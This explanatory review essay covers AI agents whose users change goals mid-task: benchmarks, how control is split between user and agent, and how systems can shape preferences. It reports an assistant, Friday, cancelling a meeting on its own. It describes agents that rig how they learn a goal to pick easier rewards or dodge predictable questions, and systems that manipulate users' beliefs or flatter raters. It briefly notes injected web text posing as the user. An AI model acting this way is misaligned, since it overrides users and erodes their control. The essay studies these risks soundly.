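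The definition of recovery can also class an appropriate response as a failure. In a sample conversation, a bank customer asks GPT-4o to unlock her card and dispute a charge. It unlocks the card, but the dispute system returns an error. She then asks about limits on wire transfers, which none of the agent's tools can look up, so GPT-4o transfers her to a human, which counts as a failure to recover under the definition. She had also named both of her scripted goals in her opening message, so the planned change of goal never really took place.

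Even when the script works as intended, the customer adds a new goal without withdrawing the old one, so the agent has to turn to the new one but rarely has to undo anything.

### Interrupting a model while it reasons

Many language models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025), Wu, Miroyan and colleagues inserted new information into this reasoning while models worked on mathematics and programming problems. For the mathematics problems, they changed a number in the problem and gave the model the correct one between 10% and 90% of the way through its reasoning.

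Accuracy fell by up to 60% when the update came late. Wu and colleagues attribute roughly 80% of the errors to what they call self-doubt, in which the model treats the update as possibly wrong and continues from the original problem. In one programming problem, a jury would score each band from 0 to *y*, and the update changed the range to 1 to *y*. The model reread the problem, identified the conflict and went back and forth between the two versions, although the researchers had told the models in advance to expect updates. GPT-OSS-20B showed little self-doubt, while Qwen3-8B and Magistral Small 1.2 showed more.

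To reduce the loss, the researchers followed each update with a few sentences written as if by the model, saying it had verified that the update came from the user. This removed the loss on two sets of easier mathematics problems but only reduced it on competition mathematics and programming. With this guidance, GPT-OSS-20B never needed more than 110% of its usual reasoning on programming problems, so continuing after a late update took much less reasoning than starting again.

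Some doubt about updates may be useful in an agent that browses the web, since a page could contain text made to look like a message from the user. A system should therefore check that an update is genuine before telling the model that it is.

Users may also interrupt to say they need an answer sooner, which changes a constraint. On harder problems, some models responded by abandoning their reasoning almost immediately, and accuracy fell by up to 30%.

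Wu and colleagues tested mainly open-weight models, because companies with closed models don't let outsiders insert text into the models' reasoning. The results may matter less for an agent that receives messages only between actions, when it isn't in the middle of reasoning.

### Requests that arrive in pieces

Models can lose track of a request even when the user never changes it. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (May 2025), Laban and Hayashi split 600 instructions into pieces. In one, the user asks how long it will take Jay to get ready for a snowball fight. Over the next few turns, she adds that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he needs 60, and that two melt every 15 minutes. They tested 15 models on six kinds of task, with ten runs for each instruction.

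Models performed 39% worse on average when the instruction arrived in pieces over several messages than when it arrived complete. Models that received all the pieces as a list in one message kept 95% of their original performance, so splitting the text did little harm in itself. With the pieces spread over several messages, scores in good runs fell by 16%, and the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled.

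Laban and Hayashi found that models tended to answer too early, make assumptions about missing information, and then rely on their earlier answers. The map agent made a similar mistake when it relied on a route it had already calculated.

They tried two ways of reminding the model what the user had said. These are GPT-4o's average scores on four of the tasks:

| How the model receives the request | Score |
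|---|---|
| One piece per turn | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, with all earlier pieces repeated | 65.3 |
| One piece per turn, with everything restated at the end | 76.6 |
| All pieces in one message | 90.9 |

In the last two rows, the model sees the whole request in a single message before its final answer. The main difference is that restating the request at the end leaves the model's earlier attempts in the conversation. This suggests that after a major revision, an agent should start a new conversation with an updated statement of the task. For the trip agent, that statement would include the user's current wishes and the tickets already bought, but not the agent's old reasons for choosing the train. Laban and Hayashi didn't test this on agents that had already taken actions, and starting over could lose useful information, such as which hotels the user had rejected.

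In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) ran a similar test with newer models in July 2026. Each conversation could include two new details, two revisions and two switches to a related task, and always ended with a problem from an existing test. The table gives the percentage of problems the models answered correctly when given each problem on its own and at the end of a conversation.

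| Model | Arithmetic | Database queries | Search | Code repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 | 98, 82 | 72, 66 | 49, 34 | 72, 0 |
| GPT 5.5 | 99, 80.5 | 80, 71 | 65, 57 | 86, 80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98, 82 | 75, 72 | 51, 40 | 86, 84 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96.5, 79.5 | 75, 68 | 55, 52 | 86, 72 |

GPT 5.5 handled goal changes far better than GPT 5.1 in search and code repair, but no better in arithmetic. GPT 5.1 scored zero on code repair largely because it used up its 100 tool calls per turn, mostly on looking through files. Kimi K2.6 was allowed 200, so the two models' scores aren't directly comparable. The code-repair test had only 50 problems, and GPT 5.5's drop amounts to three of them.

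Each of the nine models in the study solved at least 95% of the arithmetic problems in isolation, but only between 73% and 83% in conversation. The drop may be similar across models because they share a weakness, or because some of the conversations, which Tack and colleagues built with the help of GPT 5.1, were ambiguous.

### Testing goals that really change

InterruptBench and the test by Tack and colleagues both end with the original task because researchers already have a way to check the answer. If the user ends up wanting something different, researchers need a new check. *SWE-Shift* (2026) includes this case among 12 kinds of change that can affect a coding agent. When the user revises the goal, the test of success changes too, and the agent must still meet any old requirements that still apply.

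Other recent tests keep the final goal the same. *SpecPath* (2026) gives coding agents one specification through different conversation histories, so any difference in the results comes from the history. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) compares users who state everything at the start, users who add requirements as they go, and users who also report faults in the agent's work. These designs can measure how much learning the requirements gradually hurts an agent's results, which InterruptBench can't.

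*UserToolBench* (2026) includes a small trial with 10 user profiles whose preferences change over time. The model sees past interactions and a new request, and must follow the latest applicable preference. In August 2026, GLM-5 chose exactly the right sequence of tool calls 49% of the time, DeepSeek V4 Pro 38% and GPT-5.4 30%. On tasks that needed several tools, the scores fell to 26%, 16% and 12%. Difficulty using the tools may have caused these failures as much as the changing preferences did.

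Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2026) object in *Beyond Oracle Communication* that earlier tests always tell the agent when the goal has changed. In their test, Drift-Bench++, the simulated user can change her goal without fully announcing the change, and the agent has to find out what she now wants. The agent's questions can also prompt her to reconsider, much as people may form a preference when asked about it. The test limits the total number of possible changes, so an agent doesn't face more possible changes by asking more questions.

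The user in Drift-Bench++ also has limited patience. Each question uses some of it, and a rejected proposal uses more. When too little remains, the agent has to act on what it knows. Zhang and colleagues reported in September 2026 that better interaction consistently helped, but agents still did far worse than they would have with full knowledge of the user's goal.

### How closely simulated users resemble real ones

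Nearly all these tests replace the user with a script or a language model. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated users differed less from one another than the people did, and were more cooperative. They gave more information at the start, complained less when something went wrong, and in many cases rated the agents more favourably.

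These differences could bias a test of changed goals in either direction. A simulated user who states her new goal fully makes the agent's job easier. But a simulated user might also let the agent continue after it misses the change, whereas a real person might point out the mistake at once.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulated users made agents look worse than they were on difficult tasks and better than they were on moderately difficult ones. They were least accurate as substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. Changing the model that played the user changed an agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points. That is nearly as large as the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the airline tasks, so small differences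 between agents are weak evidence that one is better.

Checks on simulated users can miss serious faults. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) tested three sets of checks on a simulated user that was made to give one agent more favourable feedback than the others. The bias changed the agents' scores and rankings, but none of the sets detected it.

InterruptBench avoids some of these problems because it uses fixed messages and checks success by set rules. But its messages are unusually helpful, since each contains exactly what the agent needs to complete the task. A real user might write only "Take the flight instead" and leave the agent to work out the missing details.

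## Dividing control between user and system

An agent that gets such a short message has to pick the airline, the departure time and the seat itself. The question of how much autonomy an agent should have in such choices involves three powers: setting the goal, choosing the means and stopping the process. People often treat them as one.

### Goals, means and stopping

Suppose the user asks an agent to get her to Vienna by Friday noon for less than €200. She lets it search any site, choose between trains and flights, and buy tickets without her approval. The agent has wide freedom in how it meets the goal. But if she can change the deadline or the budget at any time, and the agent replans when she does, she still has full control over the goal itself.

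Now suppose another agent asks her to approve every click but takes its goal from a form she can't reopen. She can block any step, but the agent will keep planning the trip she described at the start. She does far more work than in the first case and has less influence over the resulting trip.

Stopping the agent requires the least from the user, because she doesn't have to know what she wants instead. But it can't undo what the agent has already done. If she stops it after it has bought her outward ticket but before it has found a hotel, she has a ticket but nowhere to stay.

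The line between goals and means depends on what the user cares about. If she wants to reach Vienna, the choice between train and flight is only a means, unless she hates flying. An agent can therefore safely choose the means only where the user has no strong view or the agent already knows her view.

Users of coding agents already divide control roughly along this line. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with the coding agent Claude Code. A language model listed the decisions in each session and judged who had made them. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Planning doesn't correspond exactly to goals, because it also included the choice of approach. The agent took about eight actions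 per message when users made most of the execution decisions, and about 16 when the agent made most of the planning decisions.

### Fixed levels of automation

The simplest way to divide control is to fix it in advance, by choosing a level of automation for the whole system or for one type of decision. Sheridan and Verplank's well-known 1978 scale has ten levels, from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores the human. At one middle level, the computer carries out its choice unless the human vetoes it within a limited time. Newer scales may describe the user's role instead. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) mentions one by Feng, McDonald and Zhang with five levels, from "operator" to "observer".

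A fixed level is easy to explain, and the user can rely on it. If the agent never pays without approval, she knows it won't spend money while she is asleep. But one level may not show which of the three powers the user has, since an observer may or may not be able to change the goal. A fixed level also doesn't adapt to circumstances. Approval before payment works well while she is at her desk, but the agent may miss a cheap ticket that goes on sale while she is on a plane.

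### Passing control back and forth

Under adjustable autonomy, the agent's freedom changes during the task. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, studied this in Electric Elves, which gave members of their research group personal assistants called Friday. If someone was running late for a meeting, their Friday could tell the others, delay the meeting or cancel it.

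In an early version, Friday learned rules for when to hand a decision to its user and waited indefinitely for the reply while the other participants sat in the meeting room. The researchers added a five-minute limit, after which Friday decided for itself. Performance improved, but one Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time ran out. Another delayed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

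Scerri and colleagues replaced the rules with transfer-of-control strategies, which are planned sequences of steps. The strategy H(5)A gives the human five minutes to decide and then lets the agent decide. A strategy can also include steps that allow more time but have a drawback, such as delaying the meeting by 15 minutes, so an agent might ask, delay, ask again and then act. The agent uses an MDP to choose each step, based on factors such as the time left, the user's location and how harmful a mistake would be.

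Delaying a decision to give the user more time to reply helps most when the chance of a reply is moderate. The extra time is unlikely to help if she probably won't answer, and she doesn't need it if she will answer in a minute. A trip agent, for example, could pay a small fee to hold a fare until the next day.

Users could also set limits. Some barred Friday from moving meetings to lunchtime, and others made it ask them in situations where they knew they would want to decide. Friday then looked for the best strategy within these limits. This keeps some of the certainty of a fixed level and lets everything else vary.

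Ten people used Electric Elves between June and December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of their meetings were late or cancelled, and Friday usually made at least half of those changes without asking. After the researchers introduced the MDP, Friday never repeated its earlier serious mistakes. That is encouraging, but the users included the system's designers, and nobody could say objectively which decisions were best. Some users also adapted to the system, arriving a minute or two early in case Friday decided they were late.

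### How long to wait for an absent user

Scerri and colleagues give a test for whether the agent should ever take a decision back. It should do so if, at some point,

expected further loss from waiting for her reply > value of her decision − value of the agent's decision

The trip example can also show when the agent should take back control. Before booking, a correct answer from the user is worth 3.2 more than the agent's own best guess. Suppose fares are rising, and waiting *t* hours reduces the value of the trip by 0.05t². The first hour lowers it by 0.05 and the eighth by 0.75. If the user is equally likely to reply at any moment and takes *m* hours on average, the agent gains 3.2/m per hour by waiting and loses 0.1t. It should stop waiting when the two are equal, at t = 32/m.

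| Average time to reply | Best deadline | Chance of a reply by then | Average gain over deciding at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 32 hours | almost 100% | 3.1 |
| 4 hours | 8 hours | 86% | 1.8 |
| 16 hours | 2 hours | 12% | 0.2 |

The agent should wait less time for a slower user, because each hour of waiting is less likely to bring an answer. If the question itself carries a penalty of 1, as before, the agent should ask the users who take one or four hours on average to answer, but not the one who takes 16. An agent that asked the slowest user and waited until the answer came would lose 22.4 on average.

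The deadline exists here because each hour of waiting does more harm than the last. If every hour did the same harm and the chance of a reply never changed, the agent would face the same choice after ten hours of silence as at the start. Scerri and colleagues conclude that in such a case, an agent that has handed over control should leave it with the user indefinitely. In practice, the chance of a reply falls as the silence continues, because it becomes more likely that the user is asleep or has no signal.

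An agent that knows why the user is silent can do better than one that follows any standard deadline. If she is on a nine-hour flight, the agent should decide at once, because waiting eight hours and then deciding without her would lose the full 3.2 that her answer was worth. If the flight takes six hours, waiting loses only 1.8, so an answer when she lands still leaves a gain of 1.4 before subtracting the penalty for asking. In Electric Elves, people took on average five minutes to reply at a workstation, an hour on a handheld device and two days when asked whether they wanted to give a talk.

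Scerri and colleagues estimated the value of several strategies for meetings. For a small meeting when the user was in her office, asking first and then acting was worth 41.9, compared with 14.8 for acting alone and −277 for waiting indefinitely. For a large meeting when the user was away from the department, asking first was worth no more than acting alone. The size of the losses depends on an assumption that the penalty for waiting grows exponentially.

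As the penalty for rescheduling a meeting rose, Friday asked its user more often at first and then less often. It needed her judgement most when the penalty was moderate. When the penalty was near zero, a mistake did little harm, and when it was very high, Friday could be confident that it should leave the meeting alone.

### How people supervise Claude Code

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but she can switch to automatic approval. In a February 2026 study, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the agent's starting and stopping), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

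Anthropic attributes this to people watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong, rather than checking each step in advance. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* instead concludes from the study that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions are fair, because the rate of intervention nearly doubles but rises by only four turns in 100.

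These figures don't show whether the supervision works. Experienced users may interrupt more because they have learned what to look for, because their tasks are harder, or because automatic approval has removed their earlier chance to object. People who reach 750 sessions are also those who liked the product enough to keep using it. A count of interruptions leaves out mistakes that nobody noticed.

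The agent also stopped on its own to ask for clarification, and did so more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35% of its stops it offered the user a choice between approaches, in 13% it asked about a vague or incomplete request, and in 11% it asked for approval. Users interrupted mainly to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).

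Only 5% of interruptions were to change the requirements mid-task. Given how often people interrupt, that is roughly one turn in every 200 to 400. People may change their minds more often than that, because changes made between turns don't count as interruptions. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, so a user can usually let the agent finish and put the change in her next message.

Anthropic was measuring its own product and used its own model to classify the reasons for stops and interruptions. Privacy rules prevented its researchers from checking the underlying data by hand. Nearly all of this work was programming, where users can test the result before relying on it, whereas a traveller often finds out that a hotel is noisy only after arriving.

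### Styles of stepping in

These averages hide large differences between people. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded 20 people who each did 20 tasks with a web agent that they could pause or take over from. They grouped the participants by how much they stepped in, when they did so and whether they gave control back:

| Style | How often the user steps in | When | What happens next |
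|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-off | Rarely | No clear pattern | The agent finishes most tasks alone |
| Takeover | Rarely | Late | The user usually finishes the task herself |
| Hands-on | Often | Fairly late | The user and agent alternate |
| Collaborative | Selectively | Earlier | The user hands control back |

The researchers set the clustering program to find four groups, so the number is partly their choice, and 20 people is a small sample for four types. The differences between the groups are still plausible. Some interventions corrected the agent's mistakes or got it past an awkward web page, but others expressed preferences that the user had left out. For example, participants only noticed that they cared about the brand of toothpaste when they saw the agent choosing one.

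Guo and colleagues then trained language models to predict when a user would step in. Participants rated an agent that used these predictions 36.8% more useful. However, users don't always step in when they should. A hands-off user may overlook a wrong booking, and an agent trained on her behaviour would learn not to ask. The researchers left the hands-off group out of the training data, so their models learned little about such users.

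How a user supervises the system is also weak evidence of what she wants from it. A traveler who never touches the browser may still have firm preferences about her arrival time.

### Working at the same time as the agent

In the web study, either the person or the agent was in control at any moment. In *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) let professional designers edit a page in the design program Figma while an agent was still working on it. In their first study, ten designers could see each step as it happened. One said, "I just see it creating a button, and I know what's happening." Most wanted to join in and show the agent what they meant. But the agent couldn't tell their edits from its own and sometimes reversed them, so they found intervening too much trouble and avoided it.

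The researchers then built Cleo, an agent that tracks the user's edits and works out whether to change its plan in response. Over two days, 12 designers worked at the same time as the agent in about a third of 255 turns. Some first noticed a preference when they saw half-finished work, and expressed it by editing the page. Others completed a task that the agent hadn't reached, or copied unfinished work to develop it separately.

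Each of these calls for a different response. The agent should apply a new colour scheme to the remaining pages, skip a task that the user has finished, and leave her private copy alone. Similarly, if the user books a hotel herself while a trip agent is comparing hotels and the agent doesn't notice, she may pay for two rooms. The study shows what people do with such a system but not how much Cleo's tracking helped, because the designers didn't do the same tasks without it.

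### Arguments for user control

Users can correct mistakes that the agent cannot detect, and many of the interruptions in Claude Code were for this purpose. But users also make mistakes. Electric Elves assumed that every reply from a user was correct, which somewhat overstated the benefit of asking. A trip agent may detect that a connection is too short when the traveller doesn't, which is a good reason to warn her but a weak reason to overrule her.

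Another argument is that the traveller is entitled to choose the trip because it uses her money and time, even if the agent would choose better. If her employer is paying, it may also be entitled to a say. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, says they should treat people as intelligent adults who can decide what is good for them. This argument is strong for letting users set goals and stop the agent. It is weaker for letting them choose the means, since hardly anyone needs a say in which fare website the agent opens first.

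People are also more willing to use a system that they can modify. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) offered people an imperfect forecasting algorithm. People were considerably more likely to use it if they could adjust its forecasts, and using it improved their results. How much they could adjust the forecasts made little difference. Designers can therefore encourage use by offering a small amount of control, but they could also win users over with a setting that changes almost nothing.

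### Arguments for autonomy

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people click "approve" so often that they stop looking closely at what they approve. A typical Claude Code session has about four messages from the user, each followed by about ten actions, so a user who approves every action does so about 40 times. Among actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, about one in 125 approvals would be for an action the user couldn't undo.

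Fatigue is a reason to ask for fewer approvals, but not to drop them all. The rare irreversible actions may account for most of the possible harm, and a user who hasn't already clicked 124 times is more likely to read the request. Delay is a better reason to let the agent act without approval when prices are rising or other people are waiting. Even then, the agent can often work on something else, such as comparing hotels, until she answers.

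Anthropic argues that regulators should ask whether people can monitor an agent and intervene, rather than require approval for every action. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion. Its position is still reasonable for searches and drafts, which the user can discard, but less so for a non-refundable ticket, where one click of approval could prevent an expensive mistake. A sensible default lets the user change the goal or stop the agent at any time, while the agent chooses the means and asks before doing anything expensive or irreversible.

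### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's equivalent of the constitution, the Model Spec, contains a chain of command for deciding which instructions apply when those from OpenAI, developers and users conflict. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that an agent with incomplete instructions should fill in the details itself while carefully controlling real-world side effects. The October 2025 version of the Spec (OpenAI, 2025) also recommends expressing uncertainty and giving users the information they need to make their own decisions. OpenAI revised the Spec in August 2026, but none of the changes named in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) concerns when an agent should check in.

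In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine people with the proper authority who act as a check on it, for instance by telling it to stop an action. This generally takes priority over Claude's other values, including helpfulness, even when Claude is confident that it is right, but it doesn't oblige Claude to do whatever a user says. In most other matters, Anthropic prefers judgement to strict rules, though it accepts that rules make sense where mistakes would be serious enough. In the Claude Code study, Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask questions when a task is ambiguous.

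OpenAI therefore puts more emphasis on filling gaps, and Anthropic on asking about them. The difference may be small in practice. If a traveller doesn't give a departure time, an agent can look up both morning and afternoon trains without side effects, and ask her only when it is ready to buy.

Both companies also let businesses that build services on their models give instructions. A travel company could tell its agent to offer only its partners' hotels. The user would then control the goal only within the range of trips the company is willing to sell, and she might not know that this range is limited.

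## Which preferences count, and how a system can influence them

Even a user with full control over the goal may want different things at different times, and the agent has to decide which of these preferences to act on. The options it shows and the questions it asks can also change what she wants, so her latest preference may be partly a result of the agent's influence.

### Choosing among successive preferences

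There are at least four sets of preferences that an agent could follow:

| Preferences | A case where following them seems right | A case where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Initial: those she had when the task began | She sets a spending limit, and later a notice saying "two seats left" tempts her to exceed it | She finds out on the way that she can't sleep on trains, and the agent books a night train home |
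| Current: those she has now | She decides that she would rather fly, and it is her money and time | Exhausted at midnight, she tells the agent to cancel the whole trip, and regrets it by breakfast |
| Final: those she has when the task is over | She dreads an early start for a mountain walk and is glad of it afterwards | She comes to like whichever hotel she got, so almost any hotel would have scored well |
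| Reflectively endorsed: those she would have after thinking it over with the relevant facts | She asks for the flight because she wrongly believes that the train is full | The agent guesses what she would want on reflection, guesses wrong and overrules her |

*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that how an AI system responds to a change in someone's preferences should depend on what caused the change. If the person's later decisions reflect better-formed preferences, the system should follow them. If she made them without considering all the information in front of her, there is a case for ignoring the change. If her preferences are still forming, the system should keep presenting cases until they settle. This is sensible, but the system has to know why she changed her mind, and that is rarely clear from a short message.

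Another approach is to give some weight to a person's values at every stage of life. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) cites the philosopher L. A. Paul, who argues that some experiences change people's values substantially. An assistant that holds users to their present values might keep them from such experiences. The paper also cites Richard Pettigrew's proposal that a rational choice should combine the values of one's past, present and future selves, each with its own weight.

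In the trip example, suppose the user has changed from type P to type T. If her earlier self has weight α and her present self 1 − α, the night train is worth 2 + 8α and the flight 10 − 6α. The agent should book the train if α is above 4/7. The threshold is the same for the probability of type P, but α is a moral judgement about how much her earlier wish should still count, not a belief that her answer to a question could change. The agent already knows what she wanted at both times.

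For ordinary tasks, the user's current preferences are the best default because she can explain them and object if the agent gets them wrong. The default is weakest when she asked the agent in advance to resist a later wish, or when the agent caused her preferences to change.

### When the user has asked to be resisted

The economist Robert Strotz showed in the 1950s that a person may not follow tomorrow the plan she thinks best today, even if nothing unexpected happens. Suppose the traveller can afford either a seat upgrade on Friday, worth 6 units of pleasure to her, or a good dinner on Saturday, worth 10. Like many people, she gives extra weight to the present, so any pleasure that isn't immediate counts for half. On Monday, the upgrade counts for 3 and the dinner for 5, so she plans to save the money for dinner. On Friday, the upgrade is immediate and counts for 6, while the dinner still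 counts for 5, so she wants to buy the upgrade.

Strotz described two ways of dealing with this. She can plan around what she will really do, or she can precommit by restricting her later choices. Ulysses precommitted when he had his sailors tie him to the mast before they passed the Sirens and told them to ignore his pleas for release. In medicine, a "Ulysses contract" is an agreement in which, for example, someone with a recurring mental illness asks in advance for treatment that she expects to refuse during an episode.

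Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe a user, Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard that instruction and order fast food.

The objection to refusing is that the present Alice will eat the meal, and her earlier self has no special right to decide for her. She may also have learned something since, such as that her test results were fine. The reply is that she also chose to ask for help against a temptation she foresaw, and an assistant that gives in at the first request makes that choice impossible.

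Both sides have a point, and which wish should count depends largely on whether Alice foresaw the later one. If she wants a burger because she is hungry and the restaurant is nearby, she is in the situation she described. She probably isn't if she wants one because nothing else is open and she hasn't eaten all day.

A delay can help an agent tell an impulse from a lasting change of mind. Suppose the traveller asks her agent on Monday to block upgrades, and the agent waits a day before acting on any request to lift the block. To get the upgrade on Friday, she would have to ask on Thursday, when both pleasures still lie ahead. She would compare 3 for the upgrade with 5 for the dinner and leave the block in place. If she has changed her mind and the dinner is now worth only 4 to her, she would compare 3 with 2 and lift the block. A delay works badly in an emergency, so a spending limit shouldn't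 keep her from getting a hotel room after she misses the last train.

An agent that refuses to buy an upgrade restrains the user much less than a rope would, because she can usually buy it herself. Even so, she should always be able to stop the agent at once, whatever she told it earlier. If the agent could dismiss "stop" as a temptation she had foreseen, it would be very hard to control.

### Learning a goal that the agent can steer

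When an agent's designers score it by preferences it learns while acting, the agent can also gain from changing what the user asks for. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a child who asks one parent for career advice and adopts whatever goal that parent names. The child gets a reward of 10 for banking, the easier career, and 1 for medicine.

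A learning process, in their terms, gives the probability of each reward function *R* after each complete history *h* of actions and observations. They define two desirable properties:

- In an *unriggable* process, the average reward function that the agent expects to learn is the same whatever policy it follows. If it can shift that average, the process is *riggable*.
- In an *uninfluenceable* process, the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment, and the agent's observations reveal those facts without changing them.

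In symbols, with μ standing for a possible environment, an uninfluenceable process satisfies

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

The agent's actions affect only what it finds out about μ. In the career example, the same process can have either property or neither, depending on what the child believes about the parents:

| What the child believes | Kind of process | Effect of choosing whom to ask |
|---|---|---|
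| Both parents would give the same answer, equally likely to be banker or doctor | Uninfluenceable | None, since either parent reveals the same fact |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently | Unriggable but influenceable | The chance of "banker" is always ½, but if the parents disagree, the choice decides the goal |
| The mother would say banker and the father doctor | Riggable | The child picks the goal |

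In the last case, the child can ask the mother, which leads to the banker's goal and a reward of 10, or ask the father, which leads to the doctor's goal and a reward of 1. The child asks the mother. Suppose that asking her carries a penalty of 1. Under the banker's goal, asking the mother is now worth 9 and asking the father 10. Under the doctor's goal, they are worth 0 and 1. Asking the father is better under both goals, but the child still asks the mother, because doing so leads to a reward of 9 under the banker's goal, while asking the father leads to a reward of 1 under the doctor's goal.

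Armstrong and colleagues prove that a process is riggable if and only if some relabelling of its reward functions would make the best-scoring policy certain to do worse than another policy by every goal the agent might learn. They also prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable and that, if the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process has the same average results as some uninfluenceable one.

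An agent can still have a reason to manipulate its goal when the process that sets the goal is unriggable. In one example, a coin toss decides which colour an agent plays at chess, and its goal is for that colour to win. Before the toss, the agent can change its goal so that it wants the other colour to win. Whether or not it does this, each colour has a probability of ½ of being the one it wants to win, so the process is unriggable. But the agent makes the switch, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

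An agent may also avoid a question whose answer it can predict. Armstrong and colleagues tested the career example in a small simulated grid, where each move carried a penalty of 0.1. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent asked neither. Its goal remained an even mixture of the two careers, so it took the banker's money and scored itself 4.9, but it scored −0.1 by the correct goal. An agent with an uninfluenceable process went straight for the doctor's stethoscope and scored 0.9.

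A trip-planning agent can influence which preference a user states by choosing when to ask. Suppose a user says "keep it cheap" when asked in the morning and "get me there sooner" after a long day at work. If cheap trips are easier to find and the agent is scored on how well it meets her stated goal, it will ask in the morning. The agent has then chosen her goal, even if its question is honest and her answer is sincere.

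In an assistance game, the agent can't do this because the user's weights are a fixed fact for it to discover. Armstrong and colleagues show that designers can make any learning process uninfluenceable by basing it on what would have happened without the agent. For example, they could tell the agent to maximise the reward function that someone would have written in an envelope an hour from now if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write its own note, but it learns nothing from that note about what the envelope would have contained.

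The envelope method fits badly with mid-task revision. Armstrong and colleagues say that a learning process that people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable. Under the envelope method, the trip agent would serve the preferences that the user would have had without the agent. Without the agent, she would never have seen the fares it found, so it would have to ignore whatever she learned from them.

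### Preferences as part of the state

Carroll and colleagues put the user's changing preferences into the model. Their dynamic-reward MDP, or DR-MDP, has the usual states *s* and actions *a*, but also a set of the user's possible cognitive states θ, which cover everything that affects how she evaluates an outcome. The transition probabilities

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

describe how each action changes both the world and the user. The reward R_θ(s, a, s′) depends on θ, so the same step can have different values depending on which version of the user scores it.

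In one of their examples, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Before he believes them, he rates being shown one at −100. Once he does believe them, he rates it at 100. Carroll and colleagues call such a case normatively ambiguous, because no single policy is best by all the preferences he might have. They compare eight ways of scoring a policy:

| Objective | Whose preferences score each step | Main weakness |
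|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user's at that step | Rewards changing her so that later steps score better |
| Final reward | The user's at the end | Ignores any earlier objection to being influenced |
| Initial reward | The user's at the start | Tends to lock in old preferences |
| Natural shifts | Those she would probably have had without the system | Can't count improvements that the system helps her make |
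| Constrained real-time | Hers at each step, but the system must leave the course of her preferences unchanged | Often permits little except doing nothing |
| Myopic | Hers now, looking only one step ahead | Still allows influence that pays off at once, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged | One set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | All the preferences she might have, each of which must rate the policy at least as good as doing nothing | Often permits only doing nothing |

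Under real-time reward, Bob's first three steps score −100, 100 and 100, and the total of 100 is enough to make converting him the best policy. Under final reward, converting him is worthwhile after a single step. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise engagement resemble the first objective, and that language models trained on people's ratings of their answers can resemble the second, because flattering or misleading the rater may raise the score as much as helping does. They acknowledge that these comparisons are simplified.

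Using the initial preferences doesn't prevent influence either. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that serves his initial wish encourages him to become a poet and then keeps him one, although he now rates every step at −10.

No planning horizon is safe, either. Carroll and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a system scored by real-time reward will influence the user if it plans far enough ahead and her changed preferences are sufficiently easier to satisfy. A short horizon removes that incentive but creates others. A recommender that looks only one step ahead may choose clickbait to get an immediate click, while one that looks further ahead can consider the resulting loss of trust.

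ParetoUD, one of Carroll and colleagues' proposals, doesn't require deciding which influence is legitimate. A policy must be at least as good as inaction by every set of preferences that the user might come to have. Among the policies that pass, the system chooses one that can't be made better by one set of preferences without becoming worse by another. For the two tickets, the result depends on what the user would do if the agent did nothing. If she would stay at home, which is worth 0, both tickets pass and the criterion can't choose between them. If she would book the night train herself, the flight fails, because type P values the flight at 4 and the train at 10. The agent then can't book the flight even if she is type T and asks for it.

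Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no definitive way to define the best policy when preferences change. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably well without such a definition.

The most direct reply, *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026), argues that influence is natural and unavoidable, so designers should limit what kinds of influence a system may have. It also objects that inaction always satisfies ParetoUD. This isn't quite right, because the second part of the criterion rules out inaction whenever another policy is better by some preferences and no worse by any. But Carroll and colleagues concede that inaction may be the only option in many domains.

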